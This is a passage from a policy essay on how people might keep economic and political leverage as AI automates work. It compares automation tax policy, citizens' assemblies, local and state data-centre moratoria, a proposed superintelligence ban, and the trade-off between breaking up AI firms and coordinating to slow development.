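Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes took at least 25% of labour income but only about 5% of the income from equipment and software. A firm can therefore profit from replacing a worker with a machine even when the machine costs more before tax.

Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax, and taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of a machine.

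cost of the worker = $50,000 × 1.25 = $62,500

highest pre-tax machine cost at which automation pays = $62,500 ÷ 1.05 ≈ $59,500

The firm would save money with a machine that costs $59,000 before tax, even though the machine uses $9,000 more in resources than the worker. With equal tax rates, the firm would automate only when the machine cost less than $50,000. Equal taxation would therefore discourage the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about most.

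South Korea decided in 2017 to reduce a tax credit for investment in automation, but in 2025 the United States permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.

Equal tax rates would not save a job that a machine could do for $5,000, but taxes on capital could raise money to support the person who lost it. One Project proposes a public dividend from AI profits, with citizens deciding how to spend it. It points to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and considers such institutions politically durable. The fund has lasted, but Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could respond by voting but could not withhold the oil revenue, which is the dependence on government that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

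### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Because the members do not run for office, they have no campaign donors to please. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes using this method worldwide in three stages. AI companies would first ask their users what AI should and should not do. People would next discuss the results online in groups. Local and national assemblies would then lead to a global assembly that could approve or replace the earlier conclusions.

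Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants to start with the companies because their chatbots already reach about a billion people. She acknowledges that users are not a representative sample of humanity and that the models may distort what people tell them. The Economist found that leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries.

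Companies have already tried parts of this plan. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles Anthropic had written itself. Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, though these were about bullying in virtual reality. OpenAI funded ten teams to test methods of public consultation. But a small internal team again wrote the new principles that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself.

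The members of an assembly have nothing to withhold, so their influence depends on what those in power have promised to do. Ireland held a referendum after its assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters changed the constitution. One Project says that France's climate convention produced binding recommendations, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Landemore expects a global agreement on AI to carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and suggests denying chips or joint research to those who refuse to take part. The assembly would need governments to impose those penalties.

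One Project cites polling in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels to help set AI rules. That support gives politicians a reason to create such panels, but it is little evidence of whether they would follow an expensive recommendation from one.

### Data-centre moratoria

Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported that American communities had adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86% to 14%, although at least one project there was almost ready for construction (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*). Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 bans, pauses and resolutions passed or under consideration in the state between June and October.

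New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on 14 July. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. It does not affect local permits and exempts Empire AI and some university research facilities. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that most other states were hesitant to follow New York.

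Voters were less hesitant, and by 4 November they had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026, with 46 of the results favouring tighter controls, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Boise, Idaho, then approved a moratorium on very large centres even though nobody had applied to build one there.

Polls also show broad opposition to local data centres. Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in May, 48% of them strongly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put local opposition at 57%. The three polls asked different questions, so the lower November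 figure does not mean that opposition had declined since May.

Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that voters' support for statewide moratoria on data centers softens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. A company could therefore satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI.

Local data center bans have so far had little effect on construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delays. Areas with moratoria contained about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, excluding a pause in Texas, and companies expected to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. Most of the bans did not cover the planned site, the permit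 it still needed or the period in which it needed one.

State permits could matter much more. Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits to data centres in September, and Oregon imposed a similar freeze in October. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect Texas to supply nearly 30% of the 62 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due to open nationwide in 2028. Companies had not begun to build most of that capacity. The three consider a long freeze in Texas the greatest risk to their forecast.

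Moratoria depend less on human labour than the other remedies do. A data centre needs land, water and electricity, and a town can refuse permission whether or not its residents have jobs. These votes support Jedlička's point about timing, since people organised before AI had caused widespread unemployment. But companies can build elsewhere, and a state or national government that wants the investment may overrule the town.

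### Limits on superintelligence and on AI's influence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

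A ban could preserve people's leverage by keeping AI from replacing most of their work, but governments would have to enforce it before that happened. One Project suggests they could enforce it through their control over advanced chips, because a few democratic states already dominate the supply chain. This would work less well if developers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer or older chips.

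Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will keep spreading and suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI systems' autonomy and restrict their ownership of assets. Progressive taxes on AI revenue could support people who lose income and pay for human participation in important sectors. Green's research gives reason to doubt the proposal for human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict rules on its own may fall behind.

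They also recommend faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate could help someone negotiate with an insurer or understand complicated legislation, but it would not give that person anything to withhold if the insurer or government refused to listen.

| Remedy | Source of leverage | If human labour is no longer needed |
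|---|---|---|
| Union contracts | Withholding work | Leverage ends when current contracts expire |
| Bargaining over data | Withholding new data, copyright | Partly survives while developers need human data |
| Antitrust and separation | Enforcement by the state | Survives if governments still answer to citizens |
| Public ownership | Voting rights in companies | Survives if the public controls its representatives |
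| Public computing | Public money, access to chips | Survives if governments keep funding it |
| Equal taxation | The state's power to tax | Raises money but no longer protects jobs |
| Citizens' assemblies | Promises to follow their decisions | Depends on who can enforce the promises |
| Data-centre moratoria | Land, water, power and permits | Survives if higher authorities respect local decisions |
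| Ban on superintelligence | State control over chips and development | Must take effect before AI replaces most work |
| Oversight and limits on AI assets | Enforcement by the state | Weakens as the cost of obeying rises |

### Dispersing power or slowing the race

Breaking up AI companies would reduce their owners' power but could make the race between them harder to slow. Suppose each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement to limit delegation to AI for a year. The chance that all of them keep it is 81% with four companies (0.95^4), but only 36% with twenty (0.95^20). More competitors would also lower AI prices, which would encourage employers to replace people sooner.

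Central control has the opposite problem, because a licensing system for AI could protect today's leading companies from new competitors. One Project argues that a single set of rules for every company is the only way out of the race, and proposes a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The risk has a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states but also recognised the special position of the five that had already tested weapons.

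Other remedies carry the same risk. Moratoria make computing power scarcer, so existing data centres become more valuable to their owners. If developers had to pay for data, Google could afford it more easily than a university or a start-up. The proposal for data bargaining would partly address this by sharing some data freely with everyone except the market leaders. A dividend from AI profits could also weaken support for a slowdown, because voters would lose money when the industry stopped growing.

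Some combinations avoid the worst of these conflicts. Making Microsoft sell its stake in OpenAI would separate a cloud company from a model developer without adding another developer to the race. Governments could then apply the same limits on dangerous development to every company, while an elected legislature and independent courts supervised the agency that enforced those limits. The agency would have to be able to refuse the companies' requests, and it would be easier to establish while governments still got most of their revenue from taxing people's wages.
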